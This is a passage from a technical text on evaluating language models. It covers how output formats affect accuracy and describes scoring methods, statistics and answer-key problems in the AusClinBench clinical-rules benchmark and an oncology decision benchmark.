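When the prompt requested a format, three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points of accuracy on average, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. But on mathematics in XML, GPT-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points when the prompt requested the format and 59.4 when the decoder enforced it. Under enforcement, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not lower its mathematics score.

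Verma (2026) attributes the loss to the decoder instead, in the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request" of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The relative effects of requesting and enforcing a format can differ between models. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, requesting a format lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 5.8 points on average, and enforcing it lowered the score by a further 2.2. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the request lowered the score by 0.9 points and enforcement by a further 1.4.

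Enforcing a format can hurt a much larger model too. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tests models on generating records such as orders and invoices. Hermes-4-405B got 92.5% right at the first attempt in plain JSON and 35.0% with constrained decoding. It reached 100% after rounds of repair.

Nguyen and colleagues judge constrained decoding more favourably. In their tests of open-weight models with matched prompts and formats, it equalled or improved on unconstrained output, partly because they counted every badly formatted reply as wrong. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on mathematics in JSON without the constraint, because almost none of its replies parsed, and 86.7% with it. Lee and colleagues would have searched the unparsed replies for an answer, so their method captures less of this benefit but better isolates the format's effect on reasoning.

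Requiring a format still makes answers worse in many open-weight models, but it does little or no harm in some newer closed ones. Lee and colleagues tested only small or fast versions of the closed models, so the effect on the largest closed models remains uncertain.

### Separating reasoning from formatting

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the decision field. This prevents the error that GPT-3.5-Turbo made in JSON mode, but it may not be enough. Lee and colleagues used formats that already included reasoning before the answer, and most open-weight models still lost accuracy. 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and answers whose length changed most were the most likely to turn from right to wrong.

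Another option is to let the model reason freely and apply the schema only to the final answer. The model can reason in prose and then switch to JSON in the same reply, or it can use hidden reasoning before the visible reply. A third option is two calls, one to answer in prose and one to convert that answer to the schema. Nguyen and colleagues compared a reasoning field with the one-reply switch and the two-call method. All the scores below are percentages from runs with constrained decoding and limits on the answer, such as exactly four letters.

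| Model | Task | Reasoning field in JSON | Prose, then JSON | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | last letters | 2.0 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | last letters | 79.6 | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | last letters | 88.9 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | mathematics | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | mathematics | 91.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 |

Free reasoning usually did better, though on last letters Qwen3-8B did best with the reasoning field. It is hard to conclude from Llama 3 8B's 2.0% that JSON generally lowers accuracy, because Kurt got 77% from the same model on the same task. Kurt also used constrained JSON with a reasoning field, but with a different prompt that included a worked example.

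Hidden reasoning also helped in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, where it significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11, eight of them on logic puzzles. But it needs enough tokens. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens with hidden reasoning on, the model ran out before writing an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Even when a model can reason freely, its final field may not match the conclusion it reached.

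Using two calls was safer, improving 42 of the 72 comparisons and significantly worsening only two. But the second call can change the decision as well as its format. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the second prompt repeated the task, which gave the model a chance to answer again. After conversion, Qwen3-8B was about 7 points more accurate on the science questions than in free text. Copying an answer cannot make it more accurate, so the second call must have changed some answers or made some readable that the scorer had missed. Conversion can also lower accuracy. With one LaTeX prompt, the same model scored 36.3 points lower on logic puzzles than it did in free text.

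Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a constrained final step that corrects an answer. A model worked out that the last letters were a, a, d and y, but then answered "aaday". The final step, which was limited to four letters, returned "aady", which was correct. A user would welcome the correction, but an evaluator who scored it would credit the model with an answer it had not given. This risk is greater when a stronger model does the conversion, as in their two-call tests, where Qwen3-32B converted the replies of models as small as Qwen3-1.7B.

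An evaluator can limit these problems by showing the converter only the first reply, without the case or the answer key, and by checking a sample of decisions before and after conversion. The first reply also needs to state everything the schema requires. If it gives no confidence, the converter will have to invent a number for a required "confidence" field.

### Testing the format as a condition

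A required format can change which model ranks first if it lowers some models' accuracy more than others', but not if it lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

Suppose the model that wrote the ten refund replies answers the same cases in prose. It gets cases 3 and 8 right this time, and its other decisions stay the same. Its accuracy is 80% in prose and 60% in JSON, a format penalty of 20 points. Ten of those points come from case 8, where the JSON was unreadable, and ten from case 3, where the decision changed. A second model that scores 70% in both formats would trail the first by 10 points in prose and lead it by 10 in JSON.

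Real models show differences of this size. On the logic puzzles in the study by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 64.8% in free text and GPT-5.4-nano scored 65.4%. When prompted for JSON, with no enforcement of the format, Qwen3-32B fell to 58.2% and GPT-5.4-nano rose to 78.9%, widening the gap from 0.6 to 20.7 points. Lee and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-5.4-nano's gains and found that most reflected better reasoning, probably because the fields led the model to work through the puzzle in order.

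Format requirements can also determine which models are included in a comparison. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges and kept only those that included valid JSON in at least 90% of their replies. That left 30 models before the researchers had checked whether any verdict was correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble with brackets and spaces, so the researchers made the parser more tolerant to avoid losing such a prominent model. Using a tolerant parser for every model from the start would have treated them equally.

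The direct test is to run the same cases in free text and in the required format, keeping the instructions and examples otherwise identical. Each condition needs repeated runs. Lee and colleagues found that 24.1% of answers that were correct in free text became wrong when the prompt requested a format, but they took one random sample per question, so some of those answers would probably have changed in a second free-text run too.

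The schema should also use the same decision words as the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the decoder to those two words barely changed accuracy, but restricting it to substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad" lowered accuracy by about 6 to 9 points.

Other restrictions can change what the test measures. A closed list of decisions makes guessing easier, and a schema that allows only valid evidence identifiers hides any tendency to cite nonexistent items. If the deployed system will use a particular schema, the relevant figure is accuracy under that schema. Showing that one model makes better decisions than another also requires the free-text result.

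## AusClinBench: decisions scored by exact match

Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, built AusClinBench so that a program scores every reply by comparing its fields with an answer key, without a model judge. Its 142 questions cover rules that clinicians in Australia must follow: what doctors may bill to Medicare, the public health insurer (52 questions); vaccination and screening (33); the conditions on which the government subsidises a medicine (24); signs that a patient needs urgent care (20); and duties to the medical regulator (13). Epstein tested 28 models between July and October 2026.

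### One question and its key

In one of the published questions, a medical practice wants to quote three genuine Google reviews on its website. The model must decide whether national law permits this and give the maximum penalty for an individual. A correct reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "abstain": false,
  "advertising_permitted": false,
  "maximum_penalty_individual_aud": 60000
}
```

The "abstain" field lets the model decline to answer. If it answers, both of the other fields must match the key. There is no partial credit, so a model that correctly answers "false" but gives the wrong penalty scores the same as one that gets both fields wrong. The benchmark has 228 answer fields: 103 numbers, 85 yes-or-no fields, 14 closed lists and 26 free-text fields. Exact match is workable for most of the benchmark because numbers and yes-or-no answers leave little room for different wording.

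Exact match becomes harsher as more fields have to match. In the ten refund replies, six decisions are correct. If the "evidence" field also had to match the key exactly, only case 9 would pass, and accuracy would fall from 60% to 10%.

Each model answered every question twice, once seeing only the question (the blind condition) and once also seeing the text of the rule Epstein had used to write the answer key. Epstein calls it a recall failure when a model is wrong blind but right with the rule, and a reasoning failure when it is wrong both times. On the advertising question, 12 of the 28 models were right blind, and all 28 were right with the rule.

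The same pattern holds across the benchmark. Epstein left out cases where a model declined to answer blind, along with 15 questions that did not suit the comparison. He then paired each model's blind answer to each remaining question with its answer when given the rule. At least one answer was wrong in 791 pairs. Of these, 684 (86%) were recall failures, 81 were reasoning failures, and in the other 26 the model was right blind and wrong with the rule. Those 26 pairs may be noise, since they are 0.8% of all pairs and two identical runs of one model disagreed on 2.8% of answers.

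The supplied rule sometimes states the answer, as with the $60,000 penalty. On 37 questions, the rule contains a value from the answer key that is missing from the blind prompt. Recall failures make up 92% of the failures on those questions and 81% on the others, so copying a stated value explains only a small part of the result. A rule can also make a yes-or-no answer obvious without containing the word "yes" or "no", and Epstein did not measure how often that happened.

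### Correct, declined and confidently wrong

Every readable answer is correct, a decline, or a confident error. AusClinBench answers include no confidence value, so a "confident" error is any wrong answer from a model that did not decline. In the refund replies the model never declines, so cases 3, 6 and 10 are confident errors, even though it gave a confidence of only 0.60 in two of them.

Epstein excludes unreadable replies, which would remove case 8 and give a confident-error rate of 3/9, or 33.3%. This choice has little effect in AusClinBench because only three blind replies failed to parse. If they counted as wrong, Claude Fable 5 would score 81.0% instead of 82.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would score 73.7% instead of 74.3%. Sonnet's unreadable reply contained two JSON objects, the second correcting the first. Epstein omitted Qwen 3.8 27B from the results because 67 of its 284 replies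 were empty.

Blind accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%, and confident errors from 6.6% to 47.8%. The table shows results for six of the 28 models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Confident error | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.7 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8 | 14.7 | 23.5 | 72.4 |
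| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral Small | 53.3 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5 | 0.7 | 47.8 | 51.9 |

Most models rarely declined, so higher accuracy nearly always meant fewer confident errors for them. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception. It was about as accurate as Mistral Small but made roughly half as many confident errors, and ten more accurate models made more confident errors than Haiku. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, answered 101 of 137 questions correctly and 36 wrongly, while Haiku answered 75 correctly and 34 wrongly, and declined 28.

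Whether Haiku or Luna is preferable depends on what happens after a model declines to answer. Haiku's 28 declines cause delay but may do no harm if a clinician takes over; otherwise, those questions go unanswered. Epstein uses accuracy as the primary outcome and the confident-error rate as the main safety measure. Neither is enough alone, since a model that declined every question would make no confident errors. Nobody checked whether the models declined the right questions.

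Part of Haiku's 20.4% may come from how Epstein ran it. He ran 25 models through an API, with an enforced schema and the temperature (which controls randomness) set to zero. In October, he ran Haiku, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The questions and instructions were the same, but this route could not enforce the schema, and he set no temperature. He also did not record whether the tool added its own instructions, which might have made Haiku more cautious. However, Opus and Sonnet declined only 1.5% and 2.2% of questions through the same route. Kimi K2.6, which ran through the API, shows a similar pattern to Haiku's.

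The guideline gives no directive on five of the vaccination questions, so a model should withhold one. The models gave one anyway in 115 of 140 blind answers (82%). Epstein scores these five questions separately, leaving 137 for the main accuracy figure. Each of the five is paired with a question on the same topic that has a settled answer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it withholds a directive on the first question and commits to an answer on the second, so always declining earns no credit. The models met this standard in 23 of 140 pairs.

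### Right answers in other words

Exact match is fair only if a correct answer can take just one form. In early September, 168 pairs of answers were scored wrong both blind and with the rule. They looked like failures of reasoning, because the model had the rule and still got the question wrong. When Epstein inspected the questions behind most of these pairs, he found that models had often given the right answer but written it differently from the key. One model answered "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another answered "only if clinically necessary" where the key had "clinically necessary". In a third case, the range "2–6" had a longer dash than the one in the key.

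Eleven questions had free-text keys with this problem. Epstein had converted two of them to closed lists on 6 September, before he counted the 168 failures. On 7 September he converted the other nine and reran every model on them. The program still required an exact match, but the models now chose from printed options. For the incorrect options, Epstein used answers that models had given earlier or real alternatives within the same rule. The prompt listed all the options alphabetically, because he had usually written the correct one first.

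| Questions | Wrong both times, before | Wrong both times, after |
|---|---|---|
| Nine converted questions | 107 | 16 |
| All other questions | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 168 | 77 |

The second row could not change, since Epstein did not rerun those questions. The whole fall of 91 comes from the nine he converted.

The conversion removed the penalty for wording, but it also gave the model a list that included the right answer, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The 91 answers were therefore not necessarily correct ones that the program had mismarked. On one converted question, the share of models that were right blind rose from 0% to 96%. They may have already known the answer and worded it differently, or the list may have helped them find it.

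Wording accounts for at least 25 of the 107 failures, because a simple cleaning program that ignores capitals, underscores, dashes and an opening "the" would have turned that many into correct answers. Random guessing from the new lists cannot explain the whole fall. The easiest converted field to guess gave a 25% chance of being right, so a model that guessed once in each condition would be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 44%. Even at that rate for every question, guessing would remove only about 47 of the 107 failures. Recognition is harder to rule out. Someone could measure the wording penalty directly by reading the saved free-text replies and counting those that meant the same as the key.

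Some questions were hard even with the lists. One rule includes the exception "unless there are exceptional circumstances", yet 13 of 28 models that had just read it chose "no exception applies". On another converted question, no model answered correctly without seeing the rule, and only two of 27 did after seeing it.

The conversion raised every model's blind score by 0.3 to 4.8 points, so scores from before and after it are not comparable. Some wording errors probably remain, because 24 questions still have a free-text field. On those questions, the cleaning program would correct only 20 of 458 wrong answers, so Epstein infers that the remaining penalty is small. But the same program recovered less than a quarter of the failures on the nine converted questions, so it is a weak test for paraphrases. Epstein therefore treats the number of reasoning failures as an upper bound.

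### Adjusting for chance

Closed lists also make it possible to score by luck. Epstein therefore reports a chance-adjusted score beside the plain accuracy. The chance of guessing a whole question is the product of the chances of guessing its fields. That is 1/2 for a yes-or-no field and 1/N for a list of N options. Numbers and free text count as 0. Each question then receives:

adjusted score = (correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

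Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the model's overall score is the average across questions.

The advertising question has a yes-or-no field and a number, so the chance of guessing it correctly is 1/2 × 0 = 0, and the adjustment leaves the score at 1 or 0. If another question has a yes-or-no field and a list of four options, the chance is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. A correct answer still scores 1, but a wrong one scores (0 − 1/8) ÷ (7/8) = −1/7. Someone who guesses at random is right once in eight attempts on average, for a mean score of 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × (−1/7) = 0.

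The refund cases have three permitted decisions, so a random guess has a 1/3 chance of being correct. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5. With case 8 counted as wrong, the total is 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 points out of 10, so the adjusted score is 40%, compared with 60% before the adjustment.

In AusClinBench the adjustment is smaller because many fields are numbers. Llama 4 Maverick drops from 51.5% to 45.6%. GPT-6 Astra Pro stays at 92.7%, so almost all its misses must have been on questions with little or no chance of a lucky guess. The adjustment also reverses the order of one close pair: Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 83.9% to 83.2% on plain accuracy but trails it by 81.9% to 82.1% after the adjustment.

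The formula assumes a person who knows nothing and picks at random, and it puts their chance of guessing a number correctly at zero. That is close to right for a penalty of $60,000, but too low for the minimum length of a treatment in years, where five and ten are obvious guesses.

### An outdated answer key

In one published question, an Aboriginal teenager has had one episode of acute rheumatic fever, an immune reaction that follows a bacterial infection and can damage the heart, but has no heart disease. The model must answer with a number, the minimum time the patient should receive preventive antibiotics.

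The original key was ten years or until age 21. Epstein had taken it from *Prescribing for people with acute rheumatic fever*, a 2017 review that gives this duration for patients with mild heart disease or none. In 2020, the national guideline shortened the duration for patients whose hearts are unaffected. The table in *Recommended duration of secondary prophylaxis*, from the guideline's publisher, RHDAustralia, gives a minimum of five years after the latest episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. Ralph and Currie (2022), who co-wrote the 2017 review, reported the change in the same journal as that review, in *Therapeutics for rheumatic fever and rheumatic heart disease*. The summary of the 2026 update in RHDAustralia's *ARF and RHD Guideline* lists only an edited footnote for the table of durations, so the key was already out of date before that update.

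The program marked 19 of the 28 models wrong, though they gave the current answer, and marked eight right for giving the 2017 answer. After Epstein corrected the answer key in October, 18 of the 19 were right. The other one had given the current answer, five years, but had also set "abstain" to true, which counts as a decline.

To guard against outdated keys, Epstein stored each question with a sentence quoted from its source, and a program fetches the source again to confirm that the sentence is still there. This check detects updates to a government web page but misses outdated advice in a journal article, because the article's text stays the same after a newer guideline replaces the advice. The 2017 review mentioned that a new edition of the guideline was due in 2018, but the program checked only the quotation.

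The old key scored 26 replies wrongly, denying credit to 18 that deserved it and giving credit to eight that did not. A deterministic scorer repeats such errors exactly, so rerunning it would not have exposed them. It did let Epstein correct the key and rescore the saved blind answers without calling any model. The affected scores moved by 0.7 points, the weight of one question in 137. He could not rescore the answers given with the rule supplied, because the models had already read the 2017 text in those prompts, so those 28 results are now missing.

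Nineteen models disagreed with the key, which might have prompted someone to check it against the current rule. A majority of models cannot replace that check, because most of them can be wrong together. On a vaccination question whose rule had recently changed, all 28 models were wrong when answering blind, and 25 of them gave the older Australian rule. On a billing question, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the primary source.

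### How precise the scores are

GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%. A different set of questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. A Wilson interval estimates how far the model's underlying accuracy could plausibly be from the observed one. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of questions, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

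margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 127 correct answers out of 137, the centre is 0.9154 and the margin is 0.0445, so the interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying accuracy. The interval extends further below 92.7% than above it because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For the refund replies, six correct out of ten gives an interval from 31.3% to 83.2%, which includes 33.3%, the accuracy of random guessing.

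Before the first run, Epstein decided to call two models separated only if their intervals did not overlap. This simple rule ignores that both models answered the same questions. He therefore also used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the two models are equally good, these questions should split about evenly between them.

The refund model scored 80% in prose and 60% in JSON. The results differ only on cases 3 and 8, which the model got right in prose and wrong in JSON. If format had no effect, both cases would favour the same format half the time, so the test gives a probability of 0.5. The 20-point gap on ten cases is therefore no evidence of a real difference.

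The 28 models make 378 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still find a difference in about 19 pairs by chance. Epstein applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each pair when there are many comparisons. The corrected test finds a difference in 154 pairs, and 155 pairs have intervals that don't overlap.

Neither method separates any two of the five highest-scoring models that ran through the API:

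| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 87.1–96.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.0% | 86.2–95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 76.9–89.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.2% | 76.1–88.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 82.2% | 74.9–87.8 |

The gap of nearly nine points between the first and third models, GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, is not statistically significant after the correction. Astra Pro got 12 more questions right. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if there were 12 questions that only Astra Pro got right and none that only Fable 5.1 did. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. After the correction, a pair at this point in the list needed a p-value below about 0.0002, so the test could not have separated these two models, whichever questions they missed. An evaluator who had named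 this one comparison in advance would have needed only the usual 0.05. The data do not support an order among the five models, but they also do not show that the five are equally good.

The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from variation between runs, and Epstein repeated a full run for only one model. They treat the questions as a sample of the precise, checkable rules he would choose to write about. That sample over-represents billing and is not a sample of clinical practice.

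### A verdict that depends on two keys

The benchmark's primary question is whether the leading model's whole interval lies below or above a threshold. In the first release, it lay below the original threshold of 90%, so the verdict was that models failed. Epstein gave a clinical reason for the later increase to 95%, arguing that one error in ten is too many for a rule that decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He also disclosed that the project would continue if the verdict was failure, and that the higher threshold made this verdict easier to reach. The current interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, contains both thresholds, so the result is undecided under either. If the leader kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to put its whole interval below 95%.

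A few mistakes in the answer key could also change the verdict at 95%. If two of the leader's 127 correct answers matched errors in the key, its interval would be 85.3% to 94.9%, and it would fail. Before the rheumatic fever question was corrected, one more error in the key would have been enough. The leader would need at least 136 correct answers out of 137 to pass.

Epstein wrote every key and has found errors in two, the rheumatic fever key and one from July. Two fellows of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners are due to review the keys independently, but they had not done so when the October version appeared. Epstein also proposes adding a pharmacist for the questions on subsidised medicines and a billing specialist for those on Medicare.

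Epstein offers the scoring program and 30 questions on request, but he keeps the other 112 questions and the saved replies private so that developers do not train models on them. The fixed rules would let anyone with the full data recompute the scores, but without it, other readers can check only part of the work.

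## The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark: fixed rules with approximate matching

Epstein turned free-text answers into closed lists because exact matching rejects correct answers worded differently from the key. Another option is to let the model answer freely and write fixed rules that accept wording close to the key, but someone then has to decide how close the wording must be. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, a test of 2,005 decisions in cancer care.

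The guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US body, supply 1,586 of the decisions. Each one places a patient at some point in a guideline and asks for the next step. In 1,337 of them, the model should stop and ask for more information, such as the result of a genetic test. In nearly all the others, it should send the patient to a different part of the guidelines. The remaining 419 come from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer, and the answer key is the treatment the patient received.

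The scorer uses no language model, but a language model carried out five of the eight stages that turned each guideline into questions and keys.

The benchmark tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. On the guideline decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with 37.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lowest with 15.8%. All nine models failed to solve the same 845 of the 2,005 decisions (42.1%). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a limit shared by the whole generation of models, but that interpretation depends on the scorer and the answer keys.

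### From reply to verdict

Suppose a woman with breast cancer develops metastases, tumours that have spread from the original one, in her brain. The key says to route her to another pathway, and gives the next step as "route to management of central nervous system metastases". A model replies:

```json
{
  "decision": "route_to_alternative_pathway",
  "next_step": "begin management of her brain metastases",
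  "rational": "Brain metastases need separate management."
}
```

The scorer first checks the reply against the schema and repairs common slips. It renames "rational" to "rationale", changes "need" to "needs", and replaces non-standard decision names with permitted ones. Renaming a field doesn't change the decision, but replacing a decision name involves some interpretation. If the reply still doesn't parse or fit the schema, the scorer records a technical failure and excludes the reply from the accuracy figure.

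Next, the scorer compares the direction of the decision with the key, mainly whether the model stops or goes ahead. Here the reply and the key both route the patient onwards, so the reply earns credit for direction regardless of how the rest is scored.

The last step scores the content. When the key calls for action, the program compares the words in "next_step" with those in the key and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. Suppose overlap means the share of the key's words that appear in the reply, ignoring small words such as "to" and "of". The key then has six words: route, management, central, nervous, system and metastases.

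| Next step in the reply | Key words found | Overlap | Passes 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| begin management of her brain metastases | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | no |
| route her to management of brain metastases | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | yes |
| route her to management of liver metastases | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | yes |

The first reply is right but narrowly fails to match, so it can be "partial" but not "correct". The third passes even though it names the wrong organ. The real scorer also checks for replies that share the key's vocabulary but recommend the opposite, but that check wouldn't catch the third reply because "liver" isn't the opposite of "brain". *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) reports that its matching program made similar errors, rejecting "GDR" for "East Germany" and accepting "Latin" for "Medieval Latin".

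When the correct decision in the key is to stop, the scorer instead compares the list of information requested in the model's answer with the list required by the key. It uses a synonym dictionary to convert different names for the same item into one, then computes precision, recall and F1, giving common words less weight. Such a weight is usually the logarithm of the total number of keys divided by the number of keys that contain the word. If there were 1,000 keys, with "status" in 500 and the gene name "BRAF" in 10, the weights would be ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 100 = 4.61. "Smoking status" would then match only 0.69 ÷ 5.30 = 13% of the weight of "BRAF status", compared with 50% if both words had equal weight.

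### Drug lists and the cut at 0.67

For the colorectal cases, the scorer converts the treatments in the reply and the key to lists of standard drug names. A reply is correct if the F1 between the lists is at least 0.67, the aim of treatment matches, and the reply contains no drug that the key rules out. Any other reply with an F1 above zero is scored "partial".

Suppose the key lists bevacizumab and FOLFOX, a standard drug combination that the scorer treats as one name. If a model recommends only FOLFOX, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.667. Taken literally, a threshold of 0.67 makes this reply "partial" by a margin of 0.003. The same happens when a model adds one drug to a single-drug key or gets two drugs right out of three. These are ordinary near misses, so writing the threshold as 0.67 rather than 2/3 could change many verdicts.

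The scorer also calculates F1 by drug class. A model that recommends capecitabine when the answer key lists fluorouracil fails the strict comparison but passes by class, because the two drugs are closely related. This separates a near substitute from an unrelated treatment, although the verdict is based on the strict score.

The published colorectal scores appear to be average F1 values rather than shares of correct verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 28.0% on the colorectal cases, but it solved 34.2% of all 2,005 decisions and 37.2% of the guideline decisions. That leaves about 96 solved cases among the 419 colorectal ones, or 23%.

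### Naming the kind of error

Accuracy gives the same zero to a model that acts too soon and one that never acts. The scorer therefore adds failure labels that name the type of error. There are 12 clinical labels and two technical ones, and a reply can have several. "Unsafe overreach" means that the model acted when the correct answer was to stop. "False stop" means that it stopped although it had enough information to proceed.

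Among the refund replies, case 6 is an unsafe overreach because the model rejected a request when the packet did not contain enough information to decide it. None of the replies is a false stop, which is an answer of "insufficient" when the key is "approve" or "reject". In cases 3 and 10, the model was right to decide but chose the wrong option, so these errors fit neither category.

Zhang and colleagues add the rates of two labels, unsafe overreach and premature commitment (choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible for it). The combined rate was 20.6% for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. Neither model gained accuracy from acting more often. GPT-5.5 came sixth on the guideline decisions with 30.2%, and Gemini 3.1 came last.

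The labels show how the model's behaviour changed as accuracy fell from 23.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 15.8% with the newer version. Over the same decisions, unsafe overreach rose from 56 cases to 158 and premature commitment from 48 to 173, while the number of times the model stopped to ask for evidence fell from 155 to 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute such changes to tuning for decisiveness, but they did not test how training affected behaviour.

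Gemini 3.1's combined rate of 20.9% is the sum of its two counts (331) divided by 1,586, so a reply with both labels would count twice. "Unsafe" means unsafe according to the key. In 920 of the 1,337 decisions where the model should ask for more information, the guideline permits two or more treatments. A model that picks a permitted treatment without asking may get the same label as one that picks a harmful treatment.

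The seven cautious models had low rates of unsafe commitments, but they chose to act in only 5.2% to 9.0% of decisions. If these percentages refer to the guideline decisions, where acting is correct in 15.7% of cases according to the answer key, each of the seven must have stopped wrongly in at least 6.7% of those decisions. The rate of unsafe commitments should therefore be reported with the rate of false stops.

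### What the oncologists checked

Two oncologists reviewed the scorer's verdicts on a sample of 225 items, each with one model's reply. Both oncologists reviewed 25 of the items, so there were 250 judgments in total. They marked five as unsure, and 228 of the other 245 (93.1%) agreed with the scorer.

Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

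A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the refund replies, the two raters are the answer key and the model. They agree on six of the nine readable cases, or 0.667. The key has four approvals, three rejections and two cases of "insufficient", while the model gave four, four and one. Two raters who assigned decisions at random in these proportions would be expected to agree at a rate of (4 × 4 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 1) ÷ 81 = 0.370. Kappa is therefore (0.667 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.370) = 0.47.

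The oncology scorer's verdicts are ordered from incorrect through partial to correct. Weighted kappa uses this order, so a disagreement of one step counts as half an agreement. Its value for agreement with the scorer was 0.939 for one oncologist (95% interval 0.870 to 0.985) and 0.790 for the other (0.671 to 0.892). The two oncologists agreed on 22 of the 25 items they shared, with a weighted kappa of 0.757.

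These values are high, but both oncologists saw the key and the scorer's verdict while judging whether that verdict was appropriate. People may accept a plausible verdict that they would not have given themselves. The clinician in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) also saw the reference reasoning while reviewing disagreements, which that paper describes as "not blinded re-annotation". The oncology paper credits two of its authors with clinical adjudication.

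The oncology study doesn't show how much of the agreement came from seeing the scorer's verdict, and hiding the verdict might not have lowered it. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians graded 79 answers without seeing a model judge's verdicts. Kappa was 0.911 between the judge and the physicians' majority view, but only 0.566 among the physicians themselves.

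### How much of the 42.1% belongs to the models

When a reply fails, the fault may lie with the model, the scorer or the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) has experts sort apparent failures into these three groups, and only the first counts against the model. A decision that no model solves deserves this check more than most, since one faulty key can make all nine models look wrong. The unsolved decisions are spread unevenly:

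| Type of decision | What the key requires | Total | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several permitted treatments | ask for information | 920 | 200 (21.7%) |
| Missing information | ask for information | 348 | 165 (47.4%) |
| Several possible pathways | ask for evidence | 69 | 24 (34.8%) |
| Move within a guideline | route the patient | 136 | 105 (77.2%) |
| Choose the pathway first | route the patient | 110 | 71 (64.5%) |
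| Only one path | proceed | 3 | 2 (66.7%) |
| Colorectal cases | the treatment given | 419 | 278 (66.3%) |

Each colorectal answer key records what one patient's physicians did. Case reports tend to describe unusual and experimental treatment, because routine care is less likely to be published. Zhang and colleagues accept that an "incorrect" verdict on these cases means only that the model did not reproduce the physician's choice. Leaving out the colorectal cases lowers the unsolved share from 42.1% to 35.7%, or 567 of the 1,586 guideline decisions.

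Clearly wrong keys explain little of the rest. Two other oncologists audited the keys of 80 unsolved decisions without seeing any model's reply. Both judged the key wrong in two cases (2.5%, interval 0.7% to 8.7%), and at least one judged it wrong in three (3.8%, interval 1.3% to 10.5%). Both could trace the key to its source in 76 cases (95.0%, interval 87.8% to 98.0%). Even at the upper limit of 10.5%, wrong keys would account for only about 60 of the 567. However, the sample over-represented some types of decision, so its rates don't apply exactly to the whole set. Only three of the 80 were colorectal cases.

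It is harder to rule out that some items have several acceptable answers. The auditors could call a key "arguable", which did not count as an error. They also did not see the models' replies. This kept the replies from influencing them, but they could not notice when a model had given another acceptable answer. In an earlier version of another medical benchmark, described in Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, clinicians found this problem by reading replies. Many replies marked as failures looked reasonable, and an audit of 150 cases traced this to labels that ignored differences between patients with the same condition.

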